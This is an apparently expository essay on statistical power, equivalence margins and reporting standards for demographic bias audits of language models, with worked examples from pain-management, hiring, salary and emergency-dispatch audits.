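These figures are a best case because they assume a true gap of exactly zero, which few models have. If the true gap is $300, an audit of 214 pairs will show equivalence 69% of the time. Reaching 80% power requires about 280 pairs if the gap is $300 and about 620 if it is $600.

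Showing that several groups are all within the margin is harder still. Every comparison has to pass, so no correction for multiple comparisons is needed, but seven independent comparisons with 80% power each would all pass only 21% of the time. For at least an 80% chance that all seven pass, each comparison needs about 368 pairs.

Some audits are too small to show equivalence whatever they find. If the standard error is above $729, the 90% interval is too wide to fit between −$1,200 and $1,200. The standard error of the audit with ten offers and two names per group is well above that limit. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies a similar rule to claims that shrinking a model leaves its accuracy unchanged. If a study has fewer test questions than an equivalence test would need, the paper labels the study's claim "underpowered for its own assertion", though the claim may still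 be true.

Counting repeated draws as independent is especially dangerous here because it makes a poor audit look like strong evidence of fairness. With ten offers and two names per group, an auditor who makes this mistake gets a standard error of $134. If the true average gap is $1,200, the auditor will declare the model equivalent about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### An audit of pain treatment

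The largest set of equivalence tests in a recent bias audit concerns pain, which human clinicians have long treated unequally. In more than 150,000 pain-related emergency department visits reported by the US health research agency AHRQ (2008), 31% of white patients and 23% of Black patients received opioids. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) asked 222 white medical students and residents to rate the pain of a Black and a white patient from 0 to 10. Those who held more false beliefs about biological differences, such as that Black people have thicker skin, rated the Black patient's pain 0.45 points lower.

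In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) described each patient as a man or woman of one of four races. For each case, they compared the models' responses for a White man with those for the other seven identities.

Their first study gave four open-weight models six cases, including a broken thigh bone and a migraine. A language model had drafted the cases, and no clinician reviewed them. The prompts either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, with two names per group. The models rated each patient's pain and chose a class of painkiller. The researchers collected 30 or 60 pairs of answers per comparison.

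No difference remained statistically significant after correction. When the researchers treated the case as the independent unit, every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point. The estimates for opioids were much less precise. The 95% intervals for differences in how often models recommended a strong opioid reached 25 percentage points in one direction and 20 in the other, so the study could have missed a disparity larger than the one among human clinicians.

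When the prompt gave only names, Gemma 3 rated all seven other identities slightly higher than White men, but this apparent pattern came from a single name. The other identities averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other name used for White men. If Greg Baker had been the only name for that group, the result could have looked like a bias against White men.

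The second study covered 24 configurations of 17 models, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. All 24 answered the six original cases, and 17 of them also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician. Of the study's 1,386 comparisons, only 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the whole study.

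That headline number overstates the evidence because 672 of the comparisons used only the six original cases. With six cases, the p-value cannot fall below 0.031, and a p-value of 0.031 would remain significant after the study-wide correction only if at least 867 of the 1,386 p-values were that small. Young and Matthews acknowledge that six cases are too few and rely mainly on the other 50 cases.

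For those 50 cases, the table shows how many of the 238 comparisons on each outcome were equivalent within various margins.

| Outcome | Wider margin | Narrower margin | Smallest margin that covers all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating (0 to 10) | 238 within 0.5 points | 237 within 0.25 points | 0.253 points |
| Offered an opioid | 229 within 10 percentage points | 170 within 5 | 16.3 |
| Offered a high dose | 222 within 10 percentage points | 118 within 5 | 15.7 |

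The result for pain ratings is strong because it would have been easy to detect a model that rated Black patients' pain 0.45 points lower, as the trainees with more false beliefs did. The opioid results are weaker, mainly because yes-or-no answers provide less information. In the least precise configurations, the minimum detectable difference was 8.7 percentage points for offering an opioid and 10.6 for a high dose.

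Six comparisons remained significant after a Holm correction applied within each combination of configuration, cue and outcome. In all six, the prompt stated the patient's race, and the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a White man's or offered a Black patient an opioid more often. Four were differences of 0.15 to 0.17 points in pain ratings, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (with and without reasoning), gpt-oss 120B and Beam. In the other two, DeepSeek with reasoning offered opioids about 10 percentage points more often to Black men and to Black women than to White men.

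Chance could have produced about this many findings. The tests on the 50 cases form 102 families, each with up to a 5% risk of containing a false finding, so up to about five families would be expected to contain one. The six results come from five families. They all point in the same direction, however, which suggests a small real effect. With race stated, Black patients received higher average ratings than White patients in 15 of 17 configurations, although the typical difference was 0.03 points and the configurations were all tested on the same cases, so their results are not independent. Giving patients more opioids is also not necessarily better care.

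Answers varied far more between configurations than between patients. The White man received a high dose in 6% of answers from one configuration and 93% from another. Two copies of Gemma 3 with the same weights, one run locally at lower precision and the other through an online service, differed by about 25 percentage points. An equivalence result for one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another.

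### Outcomes that could not have differed

In a pilot, Young and Matthews found zero or nearly zero differences between groups because the models were copying a number instead of judging the patient. The case included the patient's own pain rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two of the four models repeated that number every time, and the others did so in 83% and 61% of answers. The results would have easily passed an equivalence test, and a larger sample would only have made them look more convincing. Before the full audit, the researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of the patient's behaviour.

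Even with the ratings removed, Llama 3.2 still gave each of the six cases one fixed rating, whoever the patient was. On the clinician-written cases, nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could not have offered one much more often to the other groups. The audit could not test whether models refuse opioids to the right patients, because the reference answer in all 50 cases was to offer a low dose.

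An average can also hide differences that cancel out. Hoffman and colleagues found that trainees with fewer false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain 0.48 points higher than the white patient's, which almost exactly offset the lower ratings from trainees with more false beliefs. The trainees as a whole would probably have passed an equivalence test with a margin of half a point, even though many of them underestimated the Black patient's pain.

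### Planted disparities

An auditor can check the analysis by planting a disparity, which means adding a known difference to the data and testing whether the analysis detects it. In the salary audit, the auditor could subtract $1,200 from every figure for Black names and rerun the whole analysis. The estimated gap should grow by $1,200. If it doesn't, the code may have mixed up the groups or dropped some answers.

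Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in their rankings of patients for medical triage.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The recovered values follow the planted ones, so the analysis works. But the intervals for the two smallest planted disparities include zero, and the published ranking gap that the study was designed to test was only 0.067 positions. The triage audit would therefore find a large gap but could easily miss one as small as the published gap.

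A single planted disparity gives one estimate, which may be lucky or unlucky, so measuring power still takes the repeated simulation described earlier.

Planting a difference in the answers tests only the steps after the model has answered. In the pain pilot, the analysis would have recovered a planted gap perfectly, even though the models were copying the ratings. To test the earlier steps, the auditor can change the prompt, for example by telling the model to recommend less to one group. If the answers barely change, the outcome is too insensitive or the model isn't recognising the cue.

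### Equivalence bounds in the hiring audit

Vohra and Ravikiran's strongest evidence comes from equivalence tests. They set their margins at the gaps Lukk had published for charitable aid, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. For hiring ratings, the 90% interval for the Black–White gap ended at 0.084 points, just inside the margin. The 95% interval just excluded zero, so before correction the gap was statistically different from zero but small enough to count as equivalent to it.

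The first hiring rankings were inconclusive because the interval reached 0.174 positions, beyond the margin of 0.067. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they collected four times as many additional lists after seeing this result, with the margin already fixed. Adding lists in this way makes the test less rigorous than one with a fixed sample. The combined interval ran from a penalty of about 0.036 positions for Black names to an advantage of 0.052, so it was within the margin. For lending and triage, the minimum detectable differences in rankings were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty as large as the published one remains possible.

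Using a published effect as the margin tests whether an earlier finding extends to a new setting. It does not show that smaller gaps are harmless, because nobody derived the margin of 0.067 positions from the harm a lower ranking does to an applicant.

### Who sets the margin

Almost any audit can show equivalence if the margin is wide enough. Young and Matthews set their margin for pain ratings at one point because that is half of a two-point change that patients with chronic pain consider important. They added the equivalence tests after a review of their first draft and describe the margin as generous. One point is wider than the 0.45-point gap among the trainees with more false beliefs. Their margin for opioids, 10 percentage points, is also wider than the gap of 8 percentage points in American emergency departments. With enough cases, a model that reproduced either human disparity exactly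 could have passed the equivalence test.

A different clinical study would have given a different margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites research on back pain in which patients noticed an improvement of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, or 0.9 points out of 10. Half of that would give a margin of 0.45 points. The ratings on the 50 clinician-written cases would still count as equivalent, since all the differences were equivalent within 0.253 points, but the ratings on the six original cases would not, since they were equivalent only within 0.667 points. Readers can make this comparison because Young and Matthews reported several margins.

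When researchers have no practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their resources allow them to study as the margin. That is bad advice for a bias audit, because it gives smaller samples a more lenient margin. The salary audit with ten offers and two names per group would get a margin of about $3,160, while the one with 100 offers and 20 names would get about $1,050.

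Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in its tests of what models can report about their own computation. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but readers still have to decide whether that margin is small. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds because they rule out larger effects without declaring equivalence. It treats a very wide bound as inconclusive.

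A developer benefits from a wide margin, and so does an auditor who wants the developer's business again. In medicine, a regulator sets the limits to address this conflict. According to Tomek and colleagues, a generic drug counts as equivalent to the original if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Bias audits have no such standard, and copying this one would allow a salary gap of 20%. At a minimum, someone with no stake in the result should approve the margin before the audit begins, preferably after consulting the people a gap would harm.

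### What a report of no difference must state

A report that finds no important difference should give readers enough information to disagree with it:

- the estimated gap with its 90% and 95% intervals, in dollars, percentage points or another unit that people understand
- the margin, the reason for it, who chose it and whether they had seen any results
- the number of scenarios and names, and whether the standard error accounts for both
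- the minimum detectable difference for every outcome, including those with wide intervals
- evidence that the answers could have differed, such as the share of tied pairs, how often the model recognised the cue and the results of planted disparities
- every comparison the auditor made, and the results for individual scenarios where gaps might cancel out
- the exact model, settings, cues and dates

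The conclusion should state what the audit ruled out. For the salary audit with 100 offers and 20 names per group, it might read: "The model recommended $150 more to users with White names (90% interval: $439 less to $739 more). For job offers and names like these, we can rule out an average gap of $1,200, but not one of $600."

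## What published audits could have detected

Few published audits report everything on that list, but most describe their design in enough detail for a reader to work out the smallest gap they could have detected.

### Early warnings about small samples

In 2020, two papers warned that language researchers often relied on samples too small for their claims. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, by Card and colleagues, examined claims that a new model had beaten older ones on a public benchmark. One benchmark, MRPC, has 1,725 test questions about whether two sentences mean the same thing. Card and colleagues estimated that a new model would have to be 1.62 percentage points more accurate than the best existing one to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The claimed gains on MRPC averaged 0.63 points. They estimated that only 46% of all the past gains they checked came from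 comparisons with adequate power.

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, applied the same criticism to tests of bias. His example was a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. He calculated that a researcher would need 11,903 sentences to conclude with 95% confidence that this system is biased. WinoBias, then the largest collection of such sentences, had 3,160.

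That calculation is too pessimistic. It uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value without assuming a bell curve. With equal numbers of sentences of each kind, the requirement is

$$n > \frac{3.69 \times \left(2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{4}{3}\delta\right)}{\delta^2}$$

where *δ* is the observed gap and *σ*² is the variance of what each sentence contributes to the estimate. A sentence contributes 2 or −2 if the system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Ethayarajh set *σ*² to 4, its largest possible value, which would require the system to get every sentence wrong. If it gets 30% wrong, the variance is about 1.2 and the requirement falls to about 3,600 sentences. The ordinary formula for two separate rates is less strict still. By that formula, WinoBias could detect a gap of about 4.6 points with 80% power. His broader warning still holds for smaller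 collections and smaller gaps.

### Eight audits compared

Eight more recent studies vary widely in design. Salinas and colleagues chose 100 draws per prompt to balance statistical power against cost. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues used a model to help write 70 decision scenarios on subjects such as insurance, and varied the age, race and gender of the person in them (*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, 2023).

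Two of the eight audits are about hiring. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They then had eight models rate the versions from 1 to 5. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied Kline and colleagues' method to 14 models, with over 24,000 paired postings for each.

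*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models transcripts of emergency calls in English and Chinese and had them assign each call one of five priority levels. Each call had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the caller mentioned a headscarf. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) used recordings of people reading neutral sentences with one hand in cold or warm water. The transcripts contained no information about pain, but the researchers pressed the models for a pain score and varied the speaker's stated race.

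In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional stories of hardship, rather than demographic cues, change decisions about loans, grades or medical priority that should follow fixed rules. Their study is useful here because it has the same paired structure and reports its power in detail. The last of the eight is the salary experiment by Sorokovikova and colleagues.

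In the table, SD stands for standard deviation.

| Audit | Scenarios, cues and draws | Unit of analysis; correction | Reported effect | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | 42 prompts from 14 situations; 40 first names, one surname per race; 100 draws | Not stated; none described | Worse outcomes for Black and women's names in most situations | 0.9 SD of the names' averages |
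| Tamkin and colleagues | 70 decisions; age, race and gender | Scenario (assumed) | Minorities favoured | 0.34 SD of the gap across scenarios |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 applications; 20 full names for each race and sex | Application; none described | Women and minorities rated moderately higher | 0.07 SD of the ratings |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Over 24,000 pairs per model | Pair (assumed) | From 2.12 points in favour of White applicants to 0.61 in favour of Black ones | 0.4 to 0.6 points |
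| Guey and colleagues | 15 pairs of calls; 10 framings, 3 draws each | Draw; none described | Shifts of up to 2 levels | 0.74 SD (stated), or 1.3 SD |
| De and Pavuluri | 51 transcripts; stated race; 2 to 46 usable pairs | Speaker; none for this test | No significant gap | 0.2 to 1.3 points out of 10; none for three models |
| Chun and Elkins | 9 scenarios; emotional or neutral story; 20 draws | Answer, with checks that group answers by model | −0.1 points | 44 points per condition, 2.2 pooled (both stated) |
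| Sorokovikova and colleagues | 10 salary prompts; stated identity; 30 draws | Draw; none reported | 111 of 400 comparisons significant | 0.7 SD of the answers to one prompt |

The figures not marked as stated are recalculations, and each rests on an assumption:

- For Salinas and colleagues, the names split evenly by race, and only variation between names counts.
- For Tamkin and colleagues, only variation between scenarios counts.
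- For Gaebler and colleagues, the model rates each version once, and two ratings of the same application have a correlation of 0.5. The figure is for a comparison of two racial groups.
- For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, between 5% and 10% of pairs are discordant.
- For De and Pavuluri, the standard errors come from the published gaps and p-values, so they are rough.

The minimum detectable difference depends on the standard error, not on the effect the audit found. Recalculating it therefore differs from calculating power after the fact from the observed effect, which Card and colleagues advise against. That kind of power only restates the p-value, so a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%.

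### Too few answers

The simplest fault is a sample that is too small. De and Pavuluri could compare races only when a model gave a pain score under both descriptions, and most models often refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced two usable pairs, DeepSeek-V3 three and GPT-4o mini five. De and Pavuluri write that four models had fewer than six pairs, but their results list only these three. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value in their test is 0.0625, so no gap could have been significant.

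The larger samples also differed in the smallest gap they could detect. Llama 3.1 8B had 46 pairs, enough to detect a gap of roughly 0.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 18 pairs and could detect only gaps of about 1.3 points or more, almost three times the 0.45-point gap among medical trainees with more false beliefs about race. GPT-5.2 gave everyone the lowest score, 1. The researchers describe this as their best-powered case, but like the copied ratings in the pain-management audit, these answers had little room to differ. They call the overall result an absence of evidence and do not claim that the models are fair.

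A small sample doesn't justify claiming that a bias exists but went undetected. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) compared student essays by gender when students had a biased AI assistant, a neutral one or none, with about 20 essays per gender in each condition. With the neutral assistant, the gender difference was 0.22 standard deviations and not significant, which the paper attributes to insufficient power "rather than absent bias". The 95% interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.83, so the data are consistent with a large bias, no bias or a moderate one in the other direction.

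The study by Gaebler and colleagues shows how much smaller a gap a paired design can detect in a limited sample. Before changing any names, they compared ratings of the real applicants, of whom about 360 were Black and 312 White. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of all applicants received the top rating. A comparison of that size can detect a gap of about 9 percentage points in the share of each group receiving the top rating. The estimates were imprecise, and the racial gap changed direction depending on which rating counted as a pass. With eight versions of every application, the smallest detectable difference is 0.07 standard deviations, or about 2 percentage points if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve.

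### Many answers from few independent units

A large total can hide a small number of scenarios, names or wordings, which repeated draws cannot make up for.

The racial comparison by Salinas and colleagues used only one surname per race, pairing every Black first name with Washington and every White one with Becker. The researchers left out other surnames because they signal race less reliably, which is a reasonable concern. But the measured racial gap then includes any difference between the effects of the two surnames, and adding first names or draws cannot remove it. In the salary audit, if surnames of the same race typically moved the recommended figure by $200, this design could not reliably detect a racial gap below about $790. The gender comparison avoids this problem because men and women shared surnames.

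Guey and colleagues ran each version of a call 30 times at temperature 0, using ten different pairs of opening and closing phrases three times each. They note that the variation within these runs comes from the phrases and not from random sampling. If so, the three repeats add almost nothing, and each comparison has 10 independent observations instead of 30. The smallest detectable effect would then rise from 0.74 to about 1.3 standard deviations. They also used an unpaired test, although both versions of a call used the same phrases. A paired test would probably recover some of the lost power.

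Whether there are 30 observations per version or 10 affects the significance of some results but not others. When a caller said the man following them was Black, MiniMax M2.5 lowered the call's priority by 0.53 levels, or 0.76 standard deviations. The p-value is about 0.005 with 30 observations per version, but about 0.11 with 10. When a caller reporting a man loitering near a monument mentioned a sign that he was Muslim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the call's priority by 1.67 levels, or 3.57 standard deviations, which is clearly significant with either sample size.

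The choice of unit also matters when results are pooled across models. In English, an indication that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a bag abandoned in the subway by an average of 0.385 levels, with a p-value below 0.001. Nine of the 11 models raised the priority and one lowered it. A sign test that treats each model as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is still evidence of a general tendency, but much weaker.

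Chun and Elkins report that the smallest change in approvals they could detect in the same data was 44 points with 20 draws per condition and 2.2 points when they pooled 14,618 answers. For their nine scenarios, even the 2.2-point limit is too cautious, because it treats the two sets of answers as independent. Only 194 of 6,734 matched pairs received different decisions, about 88 in favour of the person with the emotional story and 106 against. A paired calculation lowers the detectable difference to about 0.6 points.

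The detection limit is much higher for other scenarios. If the effect of a story varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 3 points, the researchers could not detect an average effect below about 3 points with nine scenarios, however often they repeated them. The nine scenarios were also clear-cut, so a sad story had little chance of changing the answer. In one, the applicant had a credit score of 672 when the rule required 680. The researchers added three ambiguous scenarios, where a story could plausibly matter more, but the study had less power there. The interval for these three scenarios runs from −2.7 to 7.1 points, which implies a detectable difference of about 7 points.

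The 70 scenarios in the audit by Tamkin and colleagues are a better basis for a general claim, but some are flawed. The method assumes that "yes" is always the better answer for the person concerned. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found two exceptions, which ask whether to block a caller and whether to suspend an account permanently. It excluded five scenarios in all, some for other faults. Human raters had seen only 29 of the 70. The two reversed scenarios were found by reading all the scenarios, and more draws would not have exposed them. They would shrink a uniform gap by only about 6%, so they are unlikely to explain the audit's main result.

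### Many tests without a correction

Guey and colleagues tested 330 combinations of model, call and language, and describe no correction for multiple comparisons. If no cue had any effect and each test had a 5% risk of a false positive, about 16 results would be significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction with 10 independent observations per version would require an effect of about 2.1 standard deviations. The largest effects they report, between 2.2 and 5.2 standard deviations, exceed that threshold, but the many smaller ones do not, so claims about how a particular model responds to a particular call are often uncertain.

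Sorokovikova and colleagues corrected their exam comparisons but report no correction for their 400 salary comparisons. About 20 of the 400 would be significant by chance, and 111 were, so chance can explain at most about a fifth of the significant findings. The overall conclusion still holds, but without a correction it is hard to know which individual findings to trust.

In a follow-up, they combined the identities with the highest and lowest average figures into a "male Asian expatriate" and a "female Hispanic refugee", and collected new answers for both. The expatriate received significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 comparisons. Collecting new answers removes the exaggeration that comes from picking the extremes, but both rounds used the same template and the same city.

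*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* makes 27 comparisons, 14 for race and 13 for gender, but correcting for multiple comparisons matters only for the smaller effects. The 2.12-point gap in favour of White applicants is at least ten standard errors from zero if no more than 10% of pairs are discordant. The 0.61-point gap in favour of Black applicants would pass a Bonferroni correction only if fewer than about 9% of pairs were discordant.

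### Why small audits exaggerate

Low power also distorts the findings that reach significance. Card and colleagues illustrate this with a comparison of two dialogue systems in which 65% of people prefer one system. With 25 raters, the power is about 30%. A result is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 (72%) choose the same system. Every significant result in favour of the better system therefore overstates its lead, even if the researchers do nothing wrong.

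The same calculation works for any audit. At 10% power, the true effect is 0.65 standard errors from zero, but an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, so every significant estimate is at least three times the size of the true effect. The table gives the figures for other levels of power.

| Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate | Significant results in the wrong direction |
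|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.7 times the true effect | 1.1 times | Almost none |
| 50% | 1.0 times | 1.4 times | Almost none |
| 20% | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 0.5% |
| 10% | 3.0 times | 3.7 times | 4.5% |

The salary audit with ten offers and two names per group has about 20% power to detect a true gap of $1,200. An estimated gap is significant only if it exceeds about $2,100, and the estimates that do average about $2,700. A company that read only the significant results would think the gap was more than twice its true size.

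An estimate that barely reaches statistical significance deserves the most suspicion. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, essays written without an assistant differed by 0.66 standard deviations between genders (p = 0.045). At that sample size, a difference had to be at least about 0.62 standard deviations to be significant. The paper rightly advises caution about this result.

The size of a published effect can also depend on how small an effect the experiment could detect. Arcuschin and colleagues report that their smallest biases, from 1.5 to 2.2 points, came from experiments with larger samples or less strict corrections. Comparing the sizes of biases across experiments with different detection limits is therefore risky.

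### What small audits are good for

Small audits can still detect large effects. *Contaminated Collaboration* compared 19 essays with 23 and found a difference of 1.51 standard deviations among students who used the biased assistant. The paper reports a smallest detectable difference of 0.985 for this condition, although its formula gives 0.87. The observed difference is well above both, so collecting 200 more essays would mainly have made the estimate more precise.

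Small audits can also prove that a failure occurs. De and Pavuluri pressed models for pain scores on 51 transcripts, using three wordings of an urgent request from a doctor. Llama 3.1 8B invented a score with high confidence in 76% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 53%. The transcripts contained no information about pain, so each of those answers was a failure that can be identified without a comparison group.

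Observing a failure at least once takes far fewer prompts than showing that it happens more often for one group than another. If a failure happens in 5% of answers, 59 independent prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Showing that it happens in 10% of answers for one group and 5% for another takes about 430 prompts per group.

Demographic bias is always a comparison, but even a small audit can prove that a model treats two particular prompts differently. The result for Claude and the monument is an example. It would give a police department planning to use the model good reason to investigate first, although it doesn't establish how the model treats Muslims in emergency calls generally.

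Small audits are also cheap enough to run before every release, and sometimes they are the only option, for example when a doctor has to write each case. Researchers can combine them later, provided auditors publish null results too. If auditors publish only significant results, the combined estimate will be precise but exaggerated.

### Why audits contradict each other

Published audits disagree even about the direction of bias. Salinas et al. found that models disadvantage Black people and women, while Gaebler et al. and Tamkin et al. found that models favour minorities. Low power can explain only one kind of disagreement between audits.

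If two audits measure the same true effect, each with 50% power, then half the time one will find a significant gap and the other will not. Readers may see a contradiction, but the results differ only by chance. Chance rarely produces two significant results in opposite directions. Even when there is no true effect, this happens in only about one in 800 pairs of properly analysed audits.

Audits that count repeated answers as independent units can contradict each other far more often. In the salary audit with ten offers and two names per group, this mistake raises the false-positive rate to 81%. Two such audits, each with its own offers and names, would report significant gaps in opposite directions about a third of the time, and both would seem to have overwhelming evidence. Having too few scenarios and names could therefore explain many apparent contradictions that having too few answers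 cannot.

Some contradictions are too large for either explanation to account for. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the racial gap in OpenAI's models moved from 2.12 points in favour of White applicants in a 2023 model to 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in a 2024 one. This change of 2.73 points is about nine standard errors if 10% of pairs are discordant, and more if the share is lower. The paper found no significant gap in 2026, but the evidence for this further change is much weaker, because a shift of 0.6 points is only about two standard errors.

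Differences between models also do not fully explain the conflicting results. In the same audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated women higher than men, even when they reworded the prompt or left out the interview transcripts. Both audits are about hiring and have enough power, but they used different applications, jobs and forms of answer, and possibly different versions of the model.

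Salinas and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were both in the audit of teaching applications. They asked the models for amounts and probabilities, often with little information about the person. When they supplied a relevant number, such as a car's estimated value, the gaps disappeared in most situations. The teachers' applications contained a full résumé and an interview. A model with that much information may rely less on stereotypes, although this would explain a smaller gap more easily than a reversed one.

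Salinas and colleagues suggest that an earlier audit of résumés missed racial bias because it recorded only yes-or-no answers. Recording answers this way could have hidden a bias if nearly all of them were the same, but it cannot make a disadvantaged group appear to be favored.

The scenario can reverse the effect within a single audit. Guey and colleagues found that signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of the abandoned bag scenario but lowered that of the loitering scenario. Salinas and colleagues found that Black names did better in predictions about basketball, the one consistent exception to their general pattern. Tonneau and colleagues reached opposite conclusions when they used different cues for the same race. The comparison text may also affect the results. Guey and colleagues compared "a Black man" with no description of race, so their racial effects may partly reflect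 how a model responds to any fuller description of a suspect.

Audits can report different estimates without contradicting each other. The hiring audit by Vohra and Ravikiran found a rating advantage for Black names about half the size of the one Lukk found, but the two estimates differ by only 1.3 standard errors. Exaggeration in Lukk's estimate probably contributed little to the difference, since that estimate was almost four standard errors from zero.

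To find out why two audits disagree, researchers have to run both sets of prompts on the same version of a model and change one element at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran took the first step by rerunning Lukk's materials on their own models. They interpret the results as suggesting that the difference comes from the materials rather than the models, but they do not present this as established because neither effect was significant.
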